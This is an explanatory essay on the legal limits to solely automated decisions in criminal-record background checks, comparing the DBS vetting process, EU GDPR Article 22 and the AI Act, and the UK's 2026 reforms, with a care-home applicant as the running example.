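# Limits on solely automated decisions in background checks and vetting

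## How a background check becomes a decision, and where software enters it

A background check, or vetting, is a search of records about a person that an organisation runs before deciding whether that person may have a job, a home, a licence, a security clearance or some other position of trust. Checks usually cover criminal records, though landlords also look at past litigation and rent payments. The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), the public body that issues criminal-record certificates for England and Wales, issued 7,433,877 certificates in the year to March 2026, according to its *Disclosure and Barring Service Annual Report and Accounts* (2026).

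Once a background check produces a certificate, a person or software has to turn the result into "eligible", "not eligible" or "needs review", a step the screening trade calls adjudication. Software now does much of the work that leads up to adjudication, and sometimes it does the adjudication too. An organisation's decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, meaning that no person with the authority, competence and information to change the outcome considers the case before the decision takes effect. The legal argument is mostly about significant decisions, such as refusing someone a job, which have a legal effect or an effect of similar weight.

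One example makes the rules easier to compare. An applicant wants a job looking after elderly residents in an English care home. Their only conviction is for theft, nine years ago, when they were already an adult. The court did not impose a prison sentence, immediate or suspended. The applicant has a common name and is not on any barred list, a statutory register of people forbidden to do certain work with children or vulnerable adults.

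### The steps of a check

The applicant cannot apply directly to the DBS for a check at this level. A registered body, one of 566 in March 2026, checks the applicant's identity, confirms that the job qualifies and submits the form. Software plays a small part at this stage. According to DBS guidance on the police role, the bulk electronic system automatically rejects an application if, for example, a mandatory field is blank. Such a rule catches missing details but not plausible mistakes, such as a date of birth with two digits swapped, and every later search then starts from the wrong details. In its business plan for 2026-27, the DBS (2026) proposes to compare applicants' details with other government data, partly to catch such errors.

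The DBS always compares the applicant's key details first with the Police National Computer, which dates from 1974, and then with the barred lists. The computer's successor is the Law Enforcement Data Service, described in the Home Office's *LEDS* (2026), and the DBS expected to finish moving to it by June 2026. Care work requires an Enhanced check, which can also use local police files, but the DBS normally sends the application to a force only if its own systems show a potential match. In 2025-26, about 65% of Enhanced checks finished without anyone at a local force looking at them, because the systems had found no likely match. In its plan for that year, the DBS undertook to improve its matching so that fewer applications would need police input.

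A search can find only the records in its database. The DBS warns employers that it cannot access overseas criminal records. In the United States, where private firms sell checks, the screening company Checkr reported in *Sharper data, faster decisions* (2026) that its national criminal database covered 76.5% of felony records by May 2026. By the company's own measure, a search of that database alone would miss nearly a quarter of felony records.

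A hit is only a possible match. Police disclosure units work from the DBS's *GD1 Close Matching Guidance*, which lists how far two identities may differ and still count as close. Paul Lucas is close to Paul Lukas, and Mohamed Ali is close to Ali Mohamed because forenames and surnames may change places. Two dates of birth are close if any two of the day, month and year agree, or if the day and month have swapped. Bootle and Liverpool count as close places of birth. Staff can allow larger differences if they have reason to think a record may be the applicant's. These broad rules are meant to avoid missing a record that matters, but they also bring up strangers' files when an applicant has a common name, and somebody then has to rule those files out. If the DBS is unsure about a match on the national computer, it invites the applicant to give fingerprints and the police verify the identity.

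The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal regulator, published an opinion on firms that match records by name alone, *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021). Its *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* (2022) gave an economic explanation for bad data. Landlords buy reports to avoid bad tenants, so the market rewards firms for including every derogatory item they can find, while quality checks cost money. A false match, which attributes a record to the wrong person, costs the firm little.

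Once staff or software have tied a record to the applicant, disclosure rules limit what the employer may see. According to the DBS (2023), Standard and Enhanced certificates issued since October 2023 always show convictions that led to custody and convictions for specified offences, a list agreed by Parliament. Other adult convictions show for 11 years, adult cautions for six and youth convictions for five and a half. Theft is one of the offences that eventually stop appearing, according to a flow chart in the University of Cumbria's *Find out whether your conviction or caution will be filtered* (2025). The care-home applicant's conviction will therefore show for another two years. A program can do this arithmetic perfectly if the record has the right date, age and sentence. If the recorded sentence is wrong, the program will disclose a conviction that the law protects or hide one that an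 employer should see.

An Enhanced certificate can involve a good deal of human judgement, not just arithmetic, before any employer sees it. Police may add local information, including matters that never led to a conviction, if a chief officer reasonably believes it to be relevant and thinks it ought to appear. The DBS's *Overview of the Quality Assurance Framework* (2026) describes how staff match the information to the applicant, discard anything irrelevant, assess the rest for truth and proportionality, and record their reasons.

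Then the care home has to decide what a nine-year-old theft means for this job. The DBS leaves that decision to the employer, and advises employers to use its information alongside other recruitment tools, never as the sole basis. American employers often hand part of this step to software. Many start from an adjudication matrix, which the screening firm Asurint describes in *Evaluating Background Checks* as a table of the types of crime that may make a person ineligible over certain periods. In a survey published by Cisive, another screening firm, 71% of employers used one. Insight+, a Bchex product, applies the employer's rules to every report, instantly clears candidates who meet them and flags the others. An AI assistant then asks the flagged candidates for context. Its listing in a vendor directory, SHRM's *Insight+*, advertises a cut of 90% or more in review time. GoodHire also promotes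 automated adjudication, but acknowledges in its *Ultimate guide to adjudication and background checks* that people still have to oversee the results.

The software may put a charge in the wrong category, such as counting a shoplifting conviction as robbery. It may also apply a rule exactly as written to a case that nobody considered when writing it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, gives an example of the second error in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*. It describes software that eliminates people with gaps in their CVs, including those whose gap was due to serious illness.

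When a check is complete, the DBS posts the certificate to the applicant, who shows it to the employer. A registered body that applied through the bulk system also gets an electronic notice, which either confirms that the certificate contains no information or advises it to wait for the paper certificate. An employer told to wait can therefore infer that the certificate may contain information. In the United States, an applicant may hear the outcome without receiving the report. Asurint, in *Recent Lawsuit Spotlights Adverse Action and Adjudication Practices* (2022), describes a complaint by a man who learned by text from a retailer's employee that his check "did not pass". The employee added that they did not know what went into the decision. According to the complaint, the report included another person's felony. Software can now receive updates too, as Checkr announced in *Trust at Scale*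 that it was opening the status of its checks to AI agents.

### Four kinds of automation

Vendors tend to sell all of this as a single product. SHRM's *Products by Checkr*, another directory listing, describes a single "engine" that classifies charges, resolves identity discrepancies and applies the employer's criteria. These operations fail in different ways, and the law may treat them differently, so this section distinguishes four kinds of automation.

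A record match is correct if the record belongs to the person being checked, and fingerprints can often settle whether it does.

With a fixed rule, people choose the criteria in advance and a program applies them. The 11-year disclosure period is a fixed rule, and so is an employer's table of disqualifying convictions. Suppose the care home's table excluded anyone with a theft conviction in the past ten years. Software that rejected the applicant would have applied the table correctly, and any complaint would be against whoever wrote the table.

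A score or prediction estimates something that no record contains, such as whether a tenant will pay the rent. In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold AI in California, alleging that it secretly used social media profiles, location data and browsing data to assess people's "likelihood of success" in a job, according to JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*. Scores are harder to dispute than matches because nobody can prove that one person's 30% risk should have been 10%, whereas an applicant can prove that a felony belongs to somebody else.

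The newest kind is the AI-written summary or recommendation, which condenses a file for a human reader or proposes what to do with it. The DBS is trying out a tool that summarises referrals for the staff who decide whether to bar people. TazWorks, which supplies software to American screening firms, has added an AI agent that analyses charges, aliases and jurisdictions and automates routine decisions about records. TechIntelPro's *TazWorks launches AI-powered decisioning for background screening* reports a benchmark in which errors fell from 315 to under 20 in 5,000 cases. Summaries can also leave things out, and a caseworker who reads only the summary has no way of knowing what is missing.

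Many tenant-screening reports end in "accept", "reject" or "accept with conditions". Some firms derive that result from criteria the landlord chose, and others offer an overall risk score from a proprietary model, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB highlights accuracy problems in two reports on tenant background screening reports* (2022). The person reading the report may not be able to tell whether a "reject" came from the landlord's own rule or from a statistical model, because both look the same on the page.

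### The legal idea before the GDPR

France was the first to legislate on decisions by computer, in *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* (1978), before most of this software existed. Section 2 prohibited governmental and private decisions that appraised human conduct from being based solely on automatic processing that described a person's profile or personality. The rule for courts omitted the word "solely", so a judge could not base such a decision on that processing at all. Section 3 gave people the right to know and dispute the data and logic behind a result used against them.

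The same Act singled out two kinds of information, and European and UK law still does. The first was data about offences and convictions, which only courts, public authorities and certain bodies running public services could process by computer, unless another law allowed it. This is now called criminal-offence data, and it covers allegations and proceedings as well as convictions. The second was data about racial origin, political, philosophical or religious opinions, or union membership, which could be kept on computer only with the person's express consent. This is now called special category data, and it also includes health and sexual orientation. A criminal-record check deals mainly with criminal-offence data, but one file can contain both kinds, and police disclosure units have separate guidance for information about an applicant's mental health.

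Few countries copied the French ban until the European Union wrote a version of it into Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, found that the article applied only when four conditions held: there was a decision, it had legal or otherwise significant effects, it rested solely on automated processing, and the processing was intended to evaluate personal aspects such as reliability or conduct. Article 15 required only a right to object, not a prohibition like France's, so a country could allow automated decisions until somebody complained. On Bygrave's reading, even a successful objection only obliged the organisation to review its criteria critically, not to change them.

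The European Commission had given two reasons for the article. The first was that people should have a say in important decisions about them, which they lose if an institution judges them by their "data shadow" alone. The Commission also feared that a computer's output would look so objective that a human decision-maker would give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Putting a human in charge does not solve this second problem, because the human is the one who defers to the computer. Bygrave concluded that a decision is still "solely" automated if an official signs off a computer's result without actively assessing it.

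The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018 and kept the rule as Article 22. It also legally defined profiling as automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person. The ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, which is guidance for law enforcement bodies, lists performance at work, reliability and behaviour among the examples in UK law. The ICO adds that a database of criminal records may be an automated system, but the restriction applies only when an organisation takes a significant decision based solely on such processing.

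Current law and practice include at least five positions on when software alone may decide the outcome of a background check. European Union law requires a human decision by default, with exceptions. The United Kingdom has generally permitted automated decisions since 2026 and relies on a right to challenge them. American law relies mainly on notice to the applicant and, in some places, individual assessment of the record. Some statutes automatically disqualify people for listed offences, leaving little or no room for judgment. Some organisations let software clear people but never refuse them. Much of the disagreement is about four questions: whether a match, a rule or a score is already a decision, whether human reviewers actually correct the software, how accurate the records and predictions are, and whether a person can undo a wrong decision once the job has gone to someone else.

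## The case for requiring a human decision: European Union law

European Union law holds that software alone should not make decisions that seriously affect people, but it allows exceptions. Defenders of this position argue on moral grounds that applicants deserve to be judged as individuals by someone who can listen and respond to reasons, and that an identifiable person should be answerable when an organisation rejects someone.

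### Why a person should decide

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who has also worked for the ICO, developed the claim about individuals in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020). He defines individual justice as assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. A statistical model cannot do this, however good its data, because it works by generalising. It would estimate the care-home applicant's reliability from the outcomes of other people with similar records. More data narrows that group to people more like the applicant, but the estimate is still based on the group.

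A fixed rule has a related weakness, since whoever wrote it had to decide in advance which facts would count. An applicant might, for example, have stolen food during a month of sleeping rough. An employer that anticipated this could add a field for it to its form, but the next applicant's circumstances will be different.

The argument that only a person can hear such a story has weakened since Binns wrote. The AI assistant in Insight+, the screening product described above, already asks flagged candidates for context, and a language model can take in an explanation that nobody planned for. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson gave a reason for human judgement that does not depend on what software can understand. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), which is mainly about courts, they argue that people who judge others should be able to find themselves being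 judged. Unlike a program, a care-home manager might one day need an employer to overlook something in their own past.

Another argument for requiring a human decision is accountability. An applicant can ask a named manager why they refused, and a superior can overrule that manager. If software refused, the employer can blame the vendor's product and the vendor can blame the employer's criteria. But the law can make an organisation liable without requiring a human decision. The GDPR holds the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, responsible for automated and human decisions alike. Accountability therefore supports requiring a human decision only if people take more care over refusals they have to answer for. They may also just take the blame, as *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes happening to human operators who are held responsible for the failures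 of systems they had little control over.

One objection to requiring a human decision is that human judgement is inconsistent. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein report in *Noise* (2021) on an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases separately. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%. If care-home managers vary as much as that, our applicant's chances depend heavily on which manager reviews the file. A program would at least give two people with identical records the same answer.

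Defenders can reply that two people with identical records may differ in ways that matter, and that refusing both treats them consistently only on what the form happened to record. I think this reply is fair, but it doesn't justify unguided discretion.

Frederick Schauer's *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) raises a harder objection, that supposedly individual judgements are generalisations too. A manager who thinks nine years is a long time is relying on a belief about how people in general change. This is a problem for a strict reading of Binns's definition, since nobody could judge a stranger without generalising. A more modest version is still defensible, in which a person can choose which generalisation to apply and can drop it on hearing a good reason. That supports written criteria plus a human who is free to depart from them. It also assumes that the human will sometimes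 do so, which studies of human oversight give reason to doubt.

### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people only from decisions that rest solely on automated processing, "including profiling", and that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way.

There has to be a decision. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

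The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's data protection regulators do not count approval without real review as human involvement, and Bygrave read the old directive the same way. In their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018), the regulators also expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data.

The decision must have a significant effect. Recital 71, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example, so an automatic rejection for a job will normally qualify.

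Article 22 is broader in one respect than the 1995 directive, which applied only to the evaluation of personal aspects. The words "including profiling" imply that Article 22 also covers automated processing that does not evaluate personal aspects, such as a program that checks a conviction against a table.

The wording of Article 22 leaves some doubt about whether it is a prohibition or only a right to object. The regulators read it as a prohibition, and the Court of Justice agreed in SCHUFA, so an organisation can break the law even if the person affected never complains. An applicant who receives a standard rejection email usually doesn't know that a program produced it, so a right that depended on objecting would protect very few people. A breach of Article 22 can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the organisation's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

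### The three exceptions

An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Most employers would rely on this exception, but regulators interpret "necessary" strictly in their guidelines, so automation does not qualify if a less intrusive method would also work. As an example from hiring where automation may be necessary, they describe a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post. It may find it practically impossible to draw up a shortlist without first using software to sift out irrelevant ones. This reasoning is harder to apply to background checks, because employers usually run them late, on the few people they already want to hire, and a person could read that many files.

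EU or national law can also authorise an automated decision if it contains suitable safeguards. The Dutch act implementing the GDPR allows automated decisions that are needed to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task, but only if they involve no profiling. A Dutch authority can therefore let a program apply a statutory age limit but cannot rely on this provision to let a risk score decide. France allows public authorities to take some administrative decisions by algorithm alone. Its Constitutional Council accepted this in 2018, provided that the authority controls the algorithm and can explain in detail how it treated the person. An authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control. Both countries' exceptions in effect adopt the accountability argument, because they let software decide only if somebody can explain exactly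 what it did.

The last exception is the person's explicit consent. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and under Recital 42 it is not free if the person cannot refuse without suffering for it. Someone who needs a job and expects to lose it by declining a computerised check has little real choice. In its *Guidelines on Consent* (2020), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees. An employer could make consent more genuine by offering a human decision to anyone who prefers one, with no disadvantage or delay, but it would then need staff available to make those decisions, which would remove much of the reason for automating.

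An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved, a right the Court of Justice interpreted in its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment (2025). If the organisation relies on a national law instead, that law sets the safeguards.

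These rights take effect after the software has decided. They are much weaker than the prohibition because the applicant has to know about and use them, and the employer may have filled the post by then.

### What Article 10 adds for criminal records

Article 22 has a stricter rule for special category data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. An automated decision may not use this data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Criminal-offence data is not special category data, so if one of Article 22's three exceptions applies, the article itself does not stop a program from deciding on the basis of a conviction.

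Article 10 of the GDPR allows organisations to process data about convictions and offences only under the control of official authority, or if EU or national law authorises the processing and provides appropriate safeguards. An employer therefore needs a legal basis for using a criminal record, whether a person or an automated system assesses it. An applicant's consent alone does not meet this condition.

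Article 10 also allows only official authorities to control comprehensive registers of convictions, so a European company would struggle to build anything like the private criminal databases that American screening firms search.

The Court of Justice applied these rules to an informal background check in *Endemol Shine Finland* (2024). The television production company had asked a Finnish court orally whether a contestant had a criminal record. The Court of Justice held that reading such information aloud from a court's files is processing, and that courts may not disclose convictions without requiring the person asking to show a specific interest.

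In the Netherlands, an employer normally sees no criminal record and learns only whether the applicant has a certificate of conduct. The applicant requests the certificate from Justis, the justice ministry's screening authority. Justis looks at offences within a set period, usually four years, and asks whether the same offence, if repeated in this job, would create a risk to society that stands in the way of doing the job properly. If it would, Justis weighs that risk against the applicant's interests, including how long ago the offence took place and how the court dealt with it. If Justis intends to refuse the certificate, it tells the applicant and invites a response.

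Under this arrangement, one public body judges how much an old theft matters, instead of each employer or its software. That body's mistakes affect every employer that asks for the certificate.

### Police and justice bodies

The Law Enforcement Directive (2016), not the GDPR, covers police, prosecutors and prisons when they are doing law enforcement work. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person, unless a law authorises the decision and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. Article 11 has no exception for contracts or consent, because a suspect is in no position to bargain with the police. It also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of special category data.

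Article 11 covers only some vetting, because whether it applies depends on the purpose of the processing as well as on who does it. When a police force checks its own job applicants, the GDPR usually applies because the purpose is recruitment. The directive is more relevant when an authority screens people to prevent crime or protect public security.

The closest EU example is the screening of airline passengers, which has its own directive on passenger records. Software compares travellers with police databases and preset criteria, and a person has to review every positive match. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice held that authorities may not use self-learning systems that change the criteria without human intervention. It also noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had cleared at least five in six of the people the software flagged. Those figures come from a search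 for very rare offenders among huge numbers of travellers, so they don't measure how often a criminal-record check goes wrong. They do show that human review can remove many false alarms if the law makes it compulsory and the reviewer has other evidence.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 does not protect an applicant if a human made the final decision, even with heavy help from software. The EU's AI Act (2024) covers some of these cases. It classes AI systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates, whether they make the decision or only inform it.

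A provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's output despite reasons for doubt), and disregard or override the result. The employer using the system, called the deployer in the Act, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

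Article 86 of the AI Act gives anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if a human made the decision. I expect this right to be more useful to most rejected applicants than Article 22 of the GDPR, because so many employers keep a person nominally in charge.

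The Act does not cover all screening software. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a program that applies an employer's table of convictions does not count as AI under the Act. A tool that does only a narrow procedural task may avoid the high-risk category unless it profiles people. Screening private tenants is not on the high-risk list, so software that does it is high-risk only if it also performs a listed task, such as assessing creditworthiness.

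The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. They were due to apply in August 2026, but on 16 June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for a package that postponed them, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The amendment took effect in July, and the duties will now apply to recruitment systems from 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

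Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. The reason given in Recital 42, in terms close to Binns's, is that people should be judged on what they have done, not on predictions from facts such as their nationality, debts or type of car.

This ban probably covers little ordinary vetting, because a check that finds a real conviction does not rest solely on profiling. A score that rates an applicant with no criminal record as likely to steal is harder to classify. The text of Article 5 does not limit the ban to the police, so a private employer might break it. But the European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025) interpret the ban as covering private companies mainly when they act for law enforcement or have a legal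 duty to assess the risk of particular crimes, and not when a prediction about crime is incidental to protecting their own business. The guidelines do not bind courts, so an employer selling or buying a "theft risk" score would still face legal risk.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed two sets of amendments to EU digital law, both known as the Digital Omnibus. The one on the AI Act is now law. The other, which would amend the GDPR, is still going through the legislature.

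The Commission wanted to replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a statement that a decision may be solely automated if one of the three exceptions applies. It also wanted to change the contract exception so that automation could count as necessary even if a human could have made the same decision. The stated reason for the proposal was legal certainty. The proposal appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft that marks up the Commission's wording for national governments.

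*Beyond Simplification*, a paper by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objects that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi also fears that automation would become the default in employment and credit, and that human intervention would become a formality.

The switch from prohibition to permission would matter mainly in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. Otherwise, "you may do this only if" and "you may not do this unless" allow the same things.

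The change to the contract exception is much bigger. A person could make almost any hiring decision, so a strict test of necessity rules out most automated refusals. Without the comparison with a human decision, an employer could plausibly argue for automating nearly all of them. The Commission was right that the present test leaves companies unsure how many applications are too many for people to read, but it could have addressed that with a clearer threshold. Its draft kept the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, so in practice it would have moved EU law from forbidding most automated refusals to allowing them subject to challenge.

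National governments resisted the amendment at first. The Council of the EU, where they negotiate legislation, removed it from its compromise text of 20 February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* confirmed that this would leave Article 22 unchanged and recommended that governments refuse to reopen the article.

The next draft to deal with the question at length, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, reopened it. The draft restored the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision and listed the exceptions and safeguards beneath it. But its recital seems to have kept the Commission's more important point, that an organisation is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it. The recital added that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive. This test compares automated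 methods only with each other, so it would do little for an applicant who wanted a person to look at the file.

The May draft was more protective about notice. The Commission had proposed to excuse some organisations from telling people how their data is used if the relationship is simple and the person probably knows already. The May draft withheld this exemption from anyone processing data about criminal convictions or taking solely automated decisions, and its recital also excluded employment.

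Negotiators revised the text several more times after May, so the May wording on Article 22 may not be in the Council's negotiating mandate. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026) introduced a fourth compromise text in June, and ambassadors failed to agree on a later version on 7 October. They adopted the mandate on 21 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Public discussion of the mandate has mostly concerned issues other than automated decisions. For example, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* described how the mandate treats personal data, AI training and cookies but did not mention automated decisions.

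The European Parliament has yet to adopt a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The Parliament may not adopt that draft. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the file, and Rijo reports that the privacy group noyb rated 248 of those from the European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group, as weakening privacy. Rudl expects the Parliament to adopt a position in February 2027. The Parliament and the Council can negotiate a final text only after that, and the existing Article 22 remains the law until they finish.

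### The care-home applicant in the EU

If the care home were in the Netherlands instead of England, the applicant would ask Justis for a certificate of conduct. A theft from nine years ago would normally fall outside the four-year period, so Justis would issue the certificate and the home would never learn of the conviction. The national law that Article 10 requires would have settled the matter before Article 22 came up.

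Now suppose the home is in a member state whose law lets it see the conviction, and its software automatically rejects anyone with a theft in the past ten years. The rejection is a decision that denies the applicant a job without human review, so the home would need an exception. It cannot plausibly claim that it had too many applicants to read one file. No law requires it to reject people for a single old theft, and a ticked box on the application form is unlikely to count as free consent. The rejection is therefore unlawful, even though the software applied the table correctly and the record was accurate. If the contract exception is adopted as the Commission proposed, the home would have a much better defence, and the applicant would have to ask for a human review afterwards.

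The home can comply today by giving the file to a manager before anyone sends a rejection. The manager must be free to depart from the ten-year table, and ought to consider the applicant's references and what they have done since the theft. If the manager does this and still refuses, Article 22 gives the applicant no further protection, because it guarantees only a human decision, which may be as harsh as the table's.

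## The case for permitting automated decisions with a right to challenge them: United Kingdom law since 2026

The United Kingdom kept the EU's rule until 5 February 2026. Since then, organisations have generally been free to let software refuse someone a job or a home if the person can learn about the decision, argue against it and have a human reconsider it. The ICO calls this a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog.

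### Why a tested program might serve people better

Applicants usually earn nothing from a new job until their background check is finished, and a program can complete its part in seconds. An employer can also test the program on thousands of old cases, count its mistakes and correct a fault once for everybody, which isn't possible with a human decision-maker such as a care-home manager. But because the program is consistent, a fault that nobody notices affects every applicant.

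In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the fullest case against guaranteeing a human decision. He examined four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual decisions, and wider effects such as the concentration of power. He concluded that none justifies a general right.

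Huq argues that where a person and a machine-learning tool can both do a task, the tool will often make fewer errors overall. He cites an estimate by Richard Berk and colleagues that machine forecasts could cut reoffending among released domestic-violence defendants from 20% to 10%. Requiring human decisions can therefore do harm. Under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up an effective program for finding defective water pipes, and the human method that replaced it found far fewer.

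Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual standards of performance. He also suggests that some people, such as welfare claimants who fear stigma, would rather not have a human judge them. This applies well to vetting, where the manager who reads about an applicant's old theft may become the applicant's boss. A program could clear the applicant without any colleague learning of the theft.

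One of Huq's examples is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it. Better matching software would prevent some of these cases, but it would not help someone whom the current software has already confused with another person.

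Huq excludes from his argument decisions for which there is too little good data or no measurable outcome, and decisions with an ethical element. Whether a record belongs to the applicant is a question of fact, so an employer can measure how often a program gets it wrong. How long a theft should count against someone is partly an ethical question, so data on reoffending cannot settle it. A language model can now discuss that question sensibly, which the tools of 2020 could not, but there is still no correct answer to calibrate it against. Huq's argument therefore supports automating the matching of records to applicants, and perhaps the prediction of risk. It supports automatic refusal only if people have already settled the ethical question in a rule.

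Solove and Matsumi (2024) object to using human failings as a reason to hand decisions to machines. They argue that automated decisions rely too heavily on what can be quantified, and that this changes what is being decided. But they accept that people are often bad at reviewing an algorithm's output.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, also argues that requiring human oversight can lend legitimacy to bad tools. Green would make public bodies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. If human review is weak, software has to be good enough to work without it, and UK law does not require an employer to prove that before using it.

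### The government's reasons and the critics' reply

The government considered the old rules too complex, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. It wanted to remove unnecessary obstacles to innovation and efficiency while keeping safeguards against unfairness. It called the result a "more permissive framework", as quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making*.

There is some indirect evidence that the old rules held organisations back. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that only 1% of UK businesses handling digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, compared with 10% of large firms. About a third of larger firms named regulatory compliance as one of the main barriers to adopting AI. That figure covers AI in general, so it cannot show how many employers Article 22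 deterred.

The 1% figure is probably too low, because it depends on how businesses describe their own systems. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment tools between March 2025 and January 2026. Many said the tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO found that often no person was meaningfully involved. Some employers were therefore probably breaking the old prohibition without realising it. Reformers can fairly argue that the prohibition protected fewer people than it seemed to. But the new safeguards have the same weakness, because an employer that doesn't know its software is making decisions won't offer them.

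In Parliament, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones was among those who pressed for stronger limits on automated decisions. Campaign groups including the Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch opposed the change. They objected mainly that it moved the burden from the organisation, which had needed a reason to automate, to the individual, who now has to notice a bad decision and challenge it. They also objected to giving ministers power to adjust the rules. The government replied that the safeguards apply to every significant automated decision, including those that the old exceptions would not have allowed.

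The critics' objection is strongest for people with criminal records, who may be reluctant to draw more attention to those records. It also matters whether the regulator, the ICO, acts when an employer ignores a challenge. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reported that critics were threatening the ICO with legal action and accusing it of ignoring thousands of complaints. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* sets out Huq's argument that appeals can introduce errors, for example if wealthy parents persuade reviewers to raise grades that were correctly low. He would have reviewers examine a tool's overall performance as well as single cases.

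### What Articles 22A to 22D provide

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* put four new articles in place of Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026.

Article 22A puts the test of "no meaningful human involvement" into legislation and keeps the EU's threshold of a legal or similarly significant effect. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The definition of a significant decision covers favourable outcomes as well as unfavourable ones, so a decision by software to clear someone for a job may also qualify.

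Under Article 22B, software alone still may not take a significant decision based even partly on special category data unless one of two conditions is met. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data on which the decision is based. The second is that there is a substantial public interest in using the special category data, and either the decision is necessary for a contract with the person or the law requires or authorises it.

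Article 22B also stops an organisation from automating a decision on the legal basis of a "recognised legitimate interest". These interests are purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, so the organisation need not weigh its own interests against the individual's. One is safeguarding vulnerable people, which a care home might well have wanted to rely on. To automate refusals, the home needs another legal basis, such as ordinary legitimate interests, which requires it to consider the effect on applicants.

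Under Article 22C, an organisation that takes a significant decision solely by automated means must:

- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations, meaning submit arguments or evidence
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest the decision.

European law already requires most of these safeguards when an organisation relies on contract or consent. The UK has made them the general rule and no longer requires a decision to fit an exception first. The information given to the person must concern the particular decision, so repeating a privacy notice is not enough, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026).

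Article 22D lets ministers specify, in regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve, whether a type of case has meaningful human involvement. They can also specify what counts as a similarly significant effect. If ministers declared that a manager's brief approval was meaningful involvement in some kinds of vetting, those decisions would no longer count as solely automated, and the four safeguards would not apply to them.

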